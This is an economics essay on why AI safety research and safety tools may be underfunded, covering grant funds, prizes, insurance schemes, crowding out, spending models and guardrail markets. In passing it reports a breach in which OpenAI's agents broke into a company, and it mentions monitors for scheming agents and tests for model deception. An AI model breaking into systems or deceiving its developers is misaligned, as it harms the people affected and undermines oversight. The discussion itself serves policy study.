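If safety research helps every developer, they could share the cost. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI tried this in October 2023 with the AI Safety Fund, which they set up with several philanthropists. The fund totals more than $10 million, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that now manages it.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, that would share more than $5 million. Apollo received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and the biosecurity group SecureBio received money to test whether agents could carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. The grants came about a year after the fund asked for proposals, which is slow in a field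 where a model can be out of date within months.

The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent problems. It has not announced new contributions with that plan.

The amounts are tiny for companies of this size. By the lower of the earlier estimates, Anthropic's own safety research uses $10 million of computing in about eight days. A voluntary pool lets members share costs, but each still gains by contributing little and letting the others contribute more.

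ROOST, a nonprofit that provides free tools for keeping online platforms safe, has attracted more money. It started in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*. François gives the figure as $28 million in *Launching ROOST*. Both sources describe the backing at launch, so they don't show how much ROOST has spent.

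ROOST built neither of its two main tools from scratch. The chat platform Discord built and then donated one of them, Osprey, which applies a platform's rules to detect abuse as it happens. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users. In *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey*, from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, a Discord director argues that safety tools "shouldn't be a competitive advantage, but a shared foundation." Sharing a tool is easier for Discord than for Lakera because Discord does not sell safety tools. Discord needed Osprey anyway, and it benefits if other platforms improve the tool.

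The other tool, Coop, helps human moderators review content. It relies on technology that ROOST acquired from the company Cove. Buying a tool and giving it away avoids the conflict that Arrow described, because the inventor gets paid and everybody can use the invention. If funders did this often, start-ups would have another possible buyer, one that would not close the product or limit it to its own customers. Agreeing on a price is difficult, though, because the seller knows more than the funder about what the tool is worth.

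ROOST is now moving into AI safety tools. In 2026 it agreed to work with the Quebec research institute Mila (2026) on open-source tools for protecting young people who use chatbots. Small chatbot companies may benefit most, because they are the least able to buy or build such protection themselves.

### Paying only for results

A prize lets a funder pay after seeing the result, while a grant-maker has to choose researchers before anyone knows who will succeed. SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, offered $250,000 for new safety tests and named its winners in 2025. One winner, Cybench, measures how well a model can hack into computer systems. The American government's testing centre based its own version on the free copy in Inspect Evals, a publicly funded tool.

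It is hard to tell how much the prize motivated Cybench's creators, who might have written the test anyway for the sake of their academic careers. Prizes also suit people who can afford to work for months without pay, which rules out many small teams. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund is a compromise that pays in arrears as projects reach agreed milestones, according to the institute's *Grants*.

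An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if it meets a set standard, made before the product exists or when too few customers can afford it. In the best-known example, five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers received an extra payment for each dose, on condition that they kept supplying vaccines at a low price. GSK and Pfizer, the first suppliers, were already far along in developing suitable vaccines for richer markets. So the commitment is better evidence that guaranteed demand increases supply than that it leads firms to invent new products.

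AI safety has no purchase commitment on that scale, but the running example shows how one could work. The start-up declined to build a tool costing 10 because competition from a cloud company would leave it with an income of only 5. If a group of governments promised to buy 1.2 worth of the service each year for five years, the start-up would expect an income of 11 and build the tool. The governments would spend 6 on a tool worth 30 to its users, and would pay nothing if the tool failed to meet the standard.

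This approach works only if the standard separates good products from poor ones. Doctors can test a vaccine by counting how many vaccinated children fall ill, but a filter that stops last year's attacks may miss next year's. A seller could also train its filter on the test attacks, so the buyer would need to keep them secret and replace them often. That is feasible for prompt injection, but for monitors meant to catch deceptive models, nobody can yet write a standard that a poor product couldn't meet.

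Ordinary government purchasing may achieve some of the same effect with less risk. The University of Southampton's *Public research and development money unlocks lasting economic growth* (2026) argues that buying innovative products can help create markets and give businesses the confidence to invest. The institute did this on a small scale when it hired Apollo to develop tests for deception.

### Making firms buy

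A law can also create customers by requiring firms to have their systems tested. New York City has enforced such a law since July 2023. Employers that use automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. When researchers checked 391 employers several months later, they found published audits from only 18.

Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law gives employers wide discretion to decide that it doesn't apply to them. Even an employer that buys an audit has little reason to pay for a thorough one. The payment-card rules described earlier have the same weakness.

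Voluntary promises create even less dependable demand. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. An investor could not count on the accord to bring an evaluation company customers for the next five years.

Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance aims to create a buyer with a stake in whether safety tools work. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, he suggests requiring the few largest developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. The law would forbid these developers to use their own subsidiaries as insurers. Ideally, they would all use the same specialised insurer, either a mutual, which its customers own, or an association of several insurance companies.

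That insurer would have a reason to pay for research that individual developers neglect. Suppose a project costs 10 and would cut the expected losses of each of five developers by 4. No developer would pay 10 to save 4. An insurer that covered all five would save 20, so it would fund the project and give the results to every customer. If competing insurers each covered one or two developers, none could save more than 8, so the project would not happen. Trout wants a single insurer for this reason, and he describes the arrangement as forcing developers into a joint venture on safety research.

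Trout accepts that the insurer would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its customers' existing products. He expects it to support work on controlling untrustworthy agents, testing for dangerous abilities and possibly interpretability. But he most suspects a shortfall in the speculative research, so he still considers public grants essential. He also sees little need to make insurance compulsory for small accidents, because companies such as Munich Re and Armilla already sell cover for them.

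The limit on what the insurer must pay also weakens its incentive to fund research. If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion and the policy covered $20 billion, the insurer would count only 2% of the damage when deciding how much to spend. A higher limit would strengthen the incentive, but the insurer might not have the money to pay such a large claim.

The serious accident at Three Mile Island persuaded the American nuclear industry to create a body to police itself. Trout finds this somewhat encouraging and considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though the body took a long time to earn trust and federal regulators were also watching. No government has yet tried Trout's plan for AI.

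### Does outside money replace what firms would have spent?

A donor who pays for safety research may only save a developer the expense. In 2026, this objection gained attention among people who fund AI safety. It is based on the assumption that a developer pays for safety work until more of it would not be commercially worth the cost.

Suppose a developer would pay for ten safety projects a year. If a donor pays for four of them, the developer pays for only the other six, and the total is still ten. If the donor instead pays for four projects that no developer would have funded, such as methods for checking whether countries are obeying an AI treaty, the total rises to fourteen. By this argument, donors should avoid funding anything that an AI company might produce by itself a few months later.

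The Hugging Face breach made the objection more pressing. It showed customers what a badly controlled agent can do, which gave developers a stronger commercial reason to invest in safety and security. A grant for monitoring agents is therefore now more likely to replace money a developer would have spent anyway. Grants for ambitious research on new kinds of AI are less likely to do so, because the benefits are too distant for a developer to count on.

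Some people take the argument further and say that visible failures make governments and the public more willing to act, so research that prevents small failures may also delay stricter rules. This is much harder to accept, because the failures would have to be frightening enough to change policy without doing irreversible damage, and governments would have to respond sensibly. Those who make the argument agree that preventing failures becomes vital once AI systems can take over, but they don't know when that will be.

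A free tool can replace some private spending and still make people safer. The simpler objection also misses this, because it treats spending and safety as the same thing. In the earlier Gordon and Loeb example, the better product led the firm to spend less but cut the chance of a breach from 20% to 10%. Inspect replaced software that Apollo had been paying its own engineers to maintain, freeing them to work on new tests.

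How a funder pays also matters. If the funder carries out a project that a developer was already planning, the developer can cancel its own, but if the funder pays part of the cost of each additional project, the developer has a reason to do more. In Tsoy's bargaining model, a subsidy on each unit of safety data would likewise lead the developer to buy more.

### What happened in other fields

Fornaro's review of economic studies finds that public money for research usually adds to private spending rather than replacing it. In one earlier survey he discusses, around 60% of studies supported this conclusion, while the rest found replacement or no clear effect. Recent studies, which use better methods, have generally been more favourable than older ones.

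A less favorable analysis pooled 52 studies and corrected for journals' preference for striking results. It found no sign that public support reduced private spending, but firms increased their own spending only slightly. Fornaro's review is part of a project funded by Business Finland, an agency that gives research grants to companies, so the weaker results deserve attention too.

It is hard to tell whether research grants cause private spending or whether governments and companies are both attracted to the same promising fields. The most convincing studies therefore rely on rules that affect the size of grants but are unrelated to how promising a firm is. For example, European Union rules allowed thinly populated regions of Finland to offer more generous research grants, and firms there increased their own research spending as a result.

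That problem also affects the figures that governments quote. *Relationship between public and private investment in R&D*, published by the former British business department BIS, estimated that an extra £1 of public research spending led to between £1.13 and £1.60 of private spending. DSIT now uses an average of £2. Both estimates are averages across the whole economy, so they may not apply to AI safety.

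Most of this evidence concerns grants to companies for their own research, but AI safety funders often pay universities and nonprofits to do work that companies might have done. A closer comparison is Brazil, which set up public agricultural research centres from the 1970s. According to a study in Fornaro's review, the centres added research on local soils and crops without reducing what other institutions did. Brazilian farming had lacked enough of this research, much as Trout suspects AI safety lacks enough exploratory work.

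A shortage of researchers could weaken the effect of funding. One study of several rich countries found that subsidies raised research spending by more than they raised the number of research workers, so part of the money may have gone into higher pay. AI safety is a small field, and developers already compete for its best people, so a sudden increase in grants could also partly go into higher pay. The Alignment Project reduces this risk by funding mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, most of whom developers probably would not have hired to work on safety.

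### Do free tools weaken start-ups?

Inspect had been free for 14 months when investors put $18.4 million into Promptfoo. SiliconANGLE's *Promptfoo raises $18.4M to build AI security and evaluation platform* (2025) names Insight Partners as the lead investor and Andreessen Horowitz as a participant. Both firms could easily have found out about Inspect, but it may not have worried them, since the two tools have different users. Inspect was designed for researchers who test the most capable models, while Promptfoo mostly serves companies checking their own products.

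Public money has also supported companies directly. The Alignment Project offers to introduce researchers to private investors who can help them turn their work into products. Apollo, which builds its tests on Inspect and had a grant from the AI Safety Fund for research on monitors, later began selling its own monitor. Whether or not that product uses the research, Apollo gained experience through the free software and the grant without having to pay for all of it itself.

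A free base can still hurt a start-up by helping its rivals. In the earlier example, a seller did not build a tool costing 10 because competition from a copier, whose copy cost 4, would leave it with only 9. Suppose a free base saves the seller and each copier 3. The tool now costs 7, so the seller could profit against one copier. But a copy now costs only 1, so up to ten copiers could enter profitably, and the seller would earn about 4, too little to cover the tool's cost. The base helps a start-up most when it adds something that copiers can't easily get, such as recent attack data or access to an unreleased model.

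A free product that does the same job as a start-up's is a more direct threat. If ROOST and Mila produce a good filter for young people's chatbots, any company that sells one will have to compete with a nonprofit. Users would gain from this, as they do from Google's nearly free filter. Funders can limit the harm to investment by announcing early which tools they plan to give away, so that start-ups don't spend two years developing the same ones.

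## Is there a shortfall, and what besides copying could explain it?

Whether too little money goes into AI safety depends on how much would be enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that amount for one danger, the chance that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumed that people care only about their own lives, so the estimate does not depend on any duty to future generations.

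American government agencies usually value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over ten years, that is about 12% of GDP a year. These figures assume the whole risk is removed, and nobody knows how much of it money can remove.

To allow for this, Jones uses the formula

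*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, *δ*. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of average consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks *η* is plausibly at least 0.01 but has no measurement to support this. If *η* is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

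Jones then ran a fuller model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. In 65% of the runs it was best to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion. In 33% it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

The assumption about how effectively spending reduces risk matters most. In Jones's main case, spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the risk that money can eliminate, and the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The best amount falls to 7.2% if a year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of that risk, and to zero if it would eliminate a tenth.

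These percentages look too high even by Jones's valuation of life. In the main case, money can eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, so spending a year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. Each person would pay $85,000 for a benefit worth $25,000. The model seems to use units of ten years' income for spending but one year's income for the value of life. If so, the formula should give about 0.18% of GDP, or $56 billion a year, and the main case would not justify any spending.

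The argument for more spending then depends on whether the first few billion dollars would do much more good than the main case assumes. There are about 340 million Americans, so an extra $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. In the main case, an extra $1 billion would lower it by only about one in 9 million. But the main case is for a programme costing trillions, and a small programme could start with the best projects.

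Other models assume that safety work is far more effective. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a developer that shifts computing power from its customers to safety research. In the model, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower. Like Jones's results, these depend on an assumed rate at which research makes AI safer, and nobody has measured that rate.

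### What donors, governments and developers spend

The fullest current list of donations is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026. Its figures for 11 funders add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are rough. For example, the 2026 estimate for Longview Philanthropy doubles what the group directed in the first half of the year. Money that one funder passes to another can also appear twice. The list leaves out governments and developers, so the table adds one example of each.

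| What the figure covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Grants by 11 donors | 2025 | About $550 million |
| Expected grants by the same donors | 2026 | About $1.8 billion |
| Budget of the UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66 million |
| Anthropic's computing for safety research | Third quarter of 2026 | $120–300 million, estimated |

At that rate, Anthropic's safety computing would cost between $0.5 billion and $1.2 billion a year, before salaries. Other developers may spend similar amounts, but they don't publish the figures. Even a world total of $10 billion would be about 0.03% of American GDP, which is a thirtieth of Jones's 1% and less than a fifth of the lower figure of $56 billion.

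Claims of a much larger gap often rely on a narrower count of funding. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), used a global estimate of just over $100 million for 2024 and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field compiled from public records, lists about $335 million in individual grants from 2024 to mid-2026. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than that total in 2025, by the bulletin's estimate.

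A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post objected that the summary did not explain how much risk each dollar removes. The commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, because people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. That concern is a good reason to increase spending gradually, but it gives little reason to think the present amount is right.

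None of this shows that businesses spend too little on chatbot filters. Jones's figures come from the value of the lives that an extinction would end. A bank buys a filter to avoid leaking its files, so how much it should spend depends on what a leak would cost. The buyers and money in the filter market are also separate from those behind extinction research. Gartner's forecast of $2.8 billion for AI security in 2026 is larger than the expected grants of all 11 donors. Research on extinction could be badly short of money while companies bought as many filters as they needed, or the reverse.

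Researchers' opinions also suggest a shortfall, but only vaguely. In the 2023 survey that Trout cites, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,500 people who had published at leading AI venues. 70% wanted safety research to have more priority, compared with 68% in the previous survey. The median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, far above the 1% in Jones's main case.

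Respondents who wanted the subject to have more priority did not say how much should be spent on it, and they may have disagreed about how much priority it already had. They may also have wanted universities or governments to do the work, in which case their answers are weak evidence about private investment. They also answered before donations more than tripled between 2025 and 2026.

So there is probably less research on catastrophic risks than would be best for society. At least five causes besides copying could explain this shortfall, and some of them could also reduce spending on ordinary commercial tools.

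### When a firm cannot lose more than it owns

Suppose a developer with assets of $20 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million, and it would not pay $500 million to remove the danger. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. The problem arises even if courts hold the developer liable for all the harm it causes.

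Cristian Trout had argued that this was the main distortion in the AI industry. He tested the idea by asking which developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could easily have paid. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived if investors had given them more money. Trout concluded, to his surprise, that other distortions matter at least as much.

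Anthropic's finances have since strengthened his conclusion for damages of that size. It could pay $20 billion six times over with the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counts. But $20 billion is a limit of the insurance market, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. Anthropic could pay only about 13% of the damages for an accident that caused $1 trillion of harm, and if AI killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages. Limited liability is therefore a weak explanation for neglecting medium-sized accidents, but it better explains neglect of the risk that Jones studied.

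If limited liability were the main cause, richer developers should take more care over vast harms, however easy their methods are to copy. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) fit this only partly. Mistral came last, but Meta, one of the richest developers, came only fourth. Following a single company over time would be a better test. Anthropic became much richer between 2025 and 2026, so if limited liability had been holding it back, safety's share of its research computing should have risen. Anthropic has published that share for only one week, so readers can't check whether it rose.

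### One reputation for the whole industry

Customers and voters often judge an industry as a whole because they know little about the companies in it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies not involved in the accident. Each company in such an industry has a reason to take too little care, because its competitors, even careless ones, share the benefits of its precautions and the losses from its accidents.

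The American nuclear industry recognised this after the accident at Three Mile Island. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. The industry created a body to police itself, which inspects plants. The industry's mutual insurer covers only members of this body and uses the inspections to set premiums, so careless operators now pay for some of the risk they create.

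No AI accident has yet been comparable to Three Mile Island, so the evidence for AI is indirect. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These companies may be relying on the reputation of more careful developers, but they may also have smaller safety teams or care less about safety. The grades do count against the view that easy copying is the main influence on safety, because if it were, these companies could have caught up cheaply by using the filters and training methods that others have published.

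Developers who fear copying keep their methods from rivals, but a shared reputation gives them a reason to hand those methods over. A shared reputation does the most harm to the routine care a company takes with its own models. Public grades should improve that care by letting customers tell companies apart, but they would not stop copying. Customers' reactions to the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models, could also show whether the industry shares a reputation. It does if customers became warier of every developer's agents. If they became warier only of OpenAI's, each company mostly bears the consequences of its own mistakes.

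### Buyers who cannot tell which filter works

Recent tests suggest that a buyer can learn very little about a guardrail from its published score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) first tested guardrails on 1,300 public prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which was also the best free filter in Waibl and colleagues' comparison, did best, judging 91.0% of them correctly. It judged only 33.8% correctly when the researchers tested it on 145 new prompts they had written using techniques such as presenting a harmful request as professional work.

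*GuardNet* (2026) found an even larger drop for a detector from Protect AI. The paper scored filters from 0 to 1, based on how many attacks they caught and how many of their alarms were correct. The detector scored 1 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0 on 200 examples it had not seen before. Part of the drop may be unfair to the detector, because the second test may contain a different kind of attack from the one it was built to catch.

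A seller could honestly quote either of the high scores, although buyers would learn little from them about how well the filter stops unpublished attacks. A cheap imitation trained on the same public examples could look as good as a filter that cost much more to develop.

The right test also depends on the buyer's rules. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail averaged 0.283 on cases based on the European Union's AI Act, on the same scale from 0 to 1. One small version of Meta's free Llama Guard averaged 0.504, but its scores were so similar on all 27 rules that it may have been largely guessing. A company that chose Llama Guard for its higher score could therefore end up with the worse filter.

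As in the market for lemons, a seller who can't prove that its tool is better has little reason to spend more on improving it. Independent testing should help, and some has begun. In *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, Knowles (2026) reports on a paper in which a testing firm argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic tests. NSS Labs has since announced a programme that will run hundreds of thousands of test cases against AI protection products. F5, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported the paper, so buyers may want to know who pays for the tests before relying on them.

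Buyers may also be able to check a filter without seeing how it works. *CorrectGuard* (2026) used a second model to predict when a guardrail's verdict was wrong. On unfamiliar kinds of data, one group of methods beat trusting every verdict by 10 to 26 percentage points. The benefit was generally smaller for more accurate guardrails.

Trusted tests would also help distinguish this explanation from copying. If buyers' ignorance holds back investment, a good test should let the best seller raise its prices and spend more on research. But if copying is the cause, buyers could learn from the same test that a cheap copy works just as well, which would reduce the seller's income.

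### A handful of buyers

Few organisations need a test of whether the most advanced models deceive their developers. An evaluator that spends $5 million on such a test may have only three possible customers. Suppose the test is worth $4 million to each customer, and each agrees to pay half of that. The evaluator receives $6 million, a profit of $1 million. If one of the three refuses access to its models, income falls to $4 million and the evaluator loses $1 million. The other two can also demand a lower price once the evaluator has spent the money, because it has no other customers. An investor who expects this may not fund the test, even if nobody could copy it.

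Evaluators' funding fits this account. OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate the Hugging Face breach, yet Stan reports that Redwood runs on its grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood may prefer this arrangement. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes distrust of evaluators because some groups have close ties to the industry and because the field's researchers share a small pool of funders. An evaluator that earned most of its income from OpenAI would find it harder to convince anyone that its reports on OpenAI were fair. The need for independence therefore limits how much an evaluator can earn from its few customers.

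Donors don't fully solve the problem, because there are few of them too. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the $1.8 billion expected in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for another $250 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that most of the other big funders have been in the field for years, so AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in many new ones.

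Comparing tools that are equally easy to copy but have different numbers of buyers would help to show whether a lack of customers reduces investment. Apollo Research's work allows a rough comparison. Investors funded its monitor for coding agents, which thousands of companies might buy, while donations paid for much of its earlier work on deception. But the monitor also protects the customer, while a test for deception mostly protects other people, so this externality could also explain the difference in funding. If private investment in tests for deception rose after more governments began buying them, a lack of customers would be the more likely reason that investment had been low.

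### Speed

Safety research uses staff and computing power that could otherwise help a developer launch its next model. Developers want the racing model's prize for being first, and they also have to satisfy investors. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over the next five years, and they will need to earn a profit on that spending. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public, which pressures them to keep releasing better models.

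A start-up that falls behind its competitors can fail. Trout cites estimates that OpenAI spent more on research and development in 2024 than it earned in revenue, so it depended on investors who expected rapid growth. He thinks founders in this position worry more about losing their investors' support than about being sued over a rare accident. Jones told Gilson that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects its rivals to continue if it slows down, and may also believe that it is safer than they are, so it continues too.

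OpenAI's superalignment team shows how a commitment to long-term research can fail. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the company promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to the work over four years, but it disbanded the team ten months later, after the team's leaders left. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the industry's safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight, but this is an opinion column, and the estimate depends heavily on which jobs count as safety work.

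A developer in a hurry would cut whatever delays a launch, as in the reports of rushed tests, while one afraid of copying would cut the research that rivals could use most, even if it delayed nothing. The rush to launch is a poor explanation for low investment in start-ups that sell tools to developers, because a company in a race should be eager to buy a monitor or an automated test that saves its engineers time.

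### Methods that outsiders need to see

Copying most plausibly explains a shortfall in research that nobody will trust until its inventor publishes it. A company that sells a filter can keep the design secret and let customers judge it by the attacks it blocks. That doesn't work for a method meant to show that a powerful model is not hiding its aims, because the first visible sign that the method is wrong might be a catastrophe. Governments and other researchers would want to examine the method and try it themselves before they believed the result.

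Once the inventor publishes the method, every rival can use it. Secrecy protected about half of the product innovations in the Carnegie Mellon survey, but a secret method can't convince outsiders, so the inventor would lose much of the benefit it hoped for. Suppose the method costs 10 to develop and is worth 3 to each of five developers once outsiders trust it. An inventor that publishes it gets 3. One that keeps it secret may get only 1, from its own engineers' use of the method. Neither amount covers the cost of 10, although the method would be worth 15 to the industry. This adds to Trout's argument about spillovers, because the developer can't use secrecy to avoid the spillover without giving up much of the benefit.

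The history of AI control fits this argument. Researchers in this field look for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developer. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, helped found the field and published its methods. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $32 million in grants to Redwood from two donors between 2021 and 2023. Developers had at least as much use for the results as the donors did, but they left most of the early work to Redwood.

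Interpretability developed differently. The same history counts 34 papers on the subject in 2020 and 657 in 2025, but only about $1 million in individual grants. The counts rely on keyword searches and probably miss some grants, but much of the money must still have come from developers, universities and investors, even though anyone could read the results. One likely reason is that interpretability can also improve a product, as when Goodfire used it to reduce made-up answers. Having to publish seems to deter private funding mainly when a method has little commercial benefit.

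Evaluators who work inside AI developers could make it possible to test whether fear of copying limits spending on safety methods. METR's staff at Anthropic could examine a secret method and report whether it works, without giving it to competitors. If governments and customers accepted such reports, a developer could earn trust without publishing the method. If developers then spent much more on such methods, fear of copying had probably held them back. If they still spent little, they probably never expected to gain enough from the methods, even with no rival able to use them.
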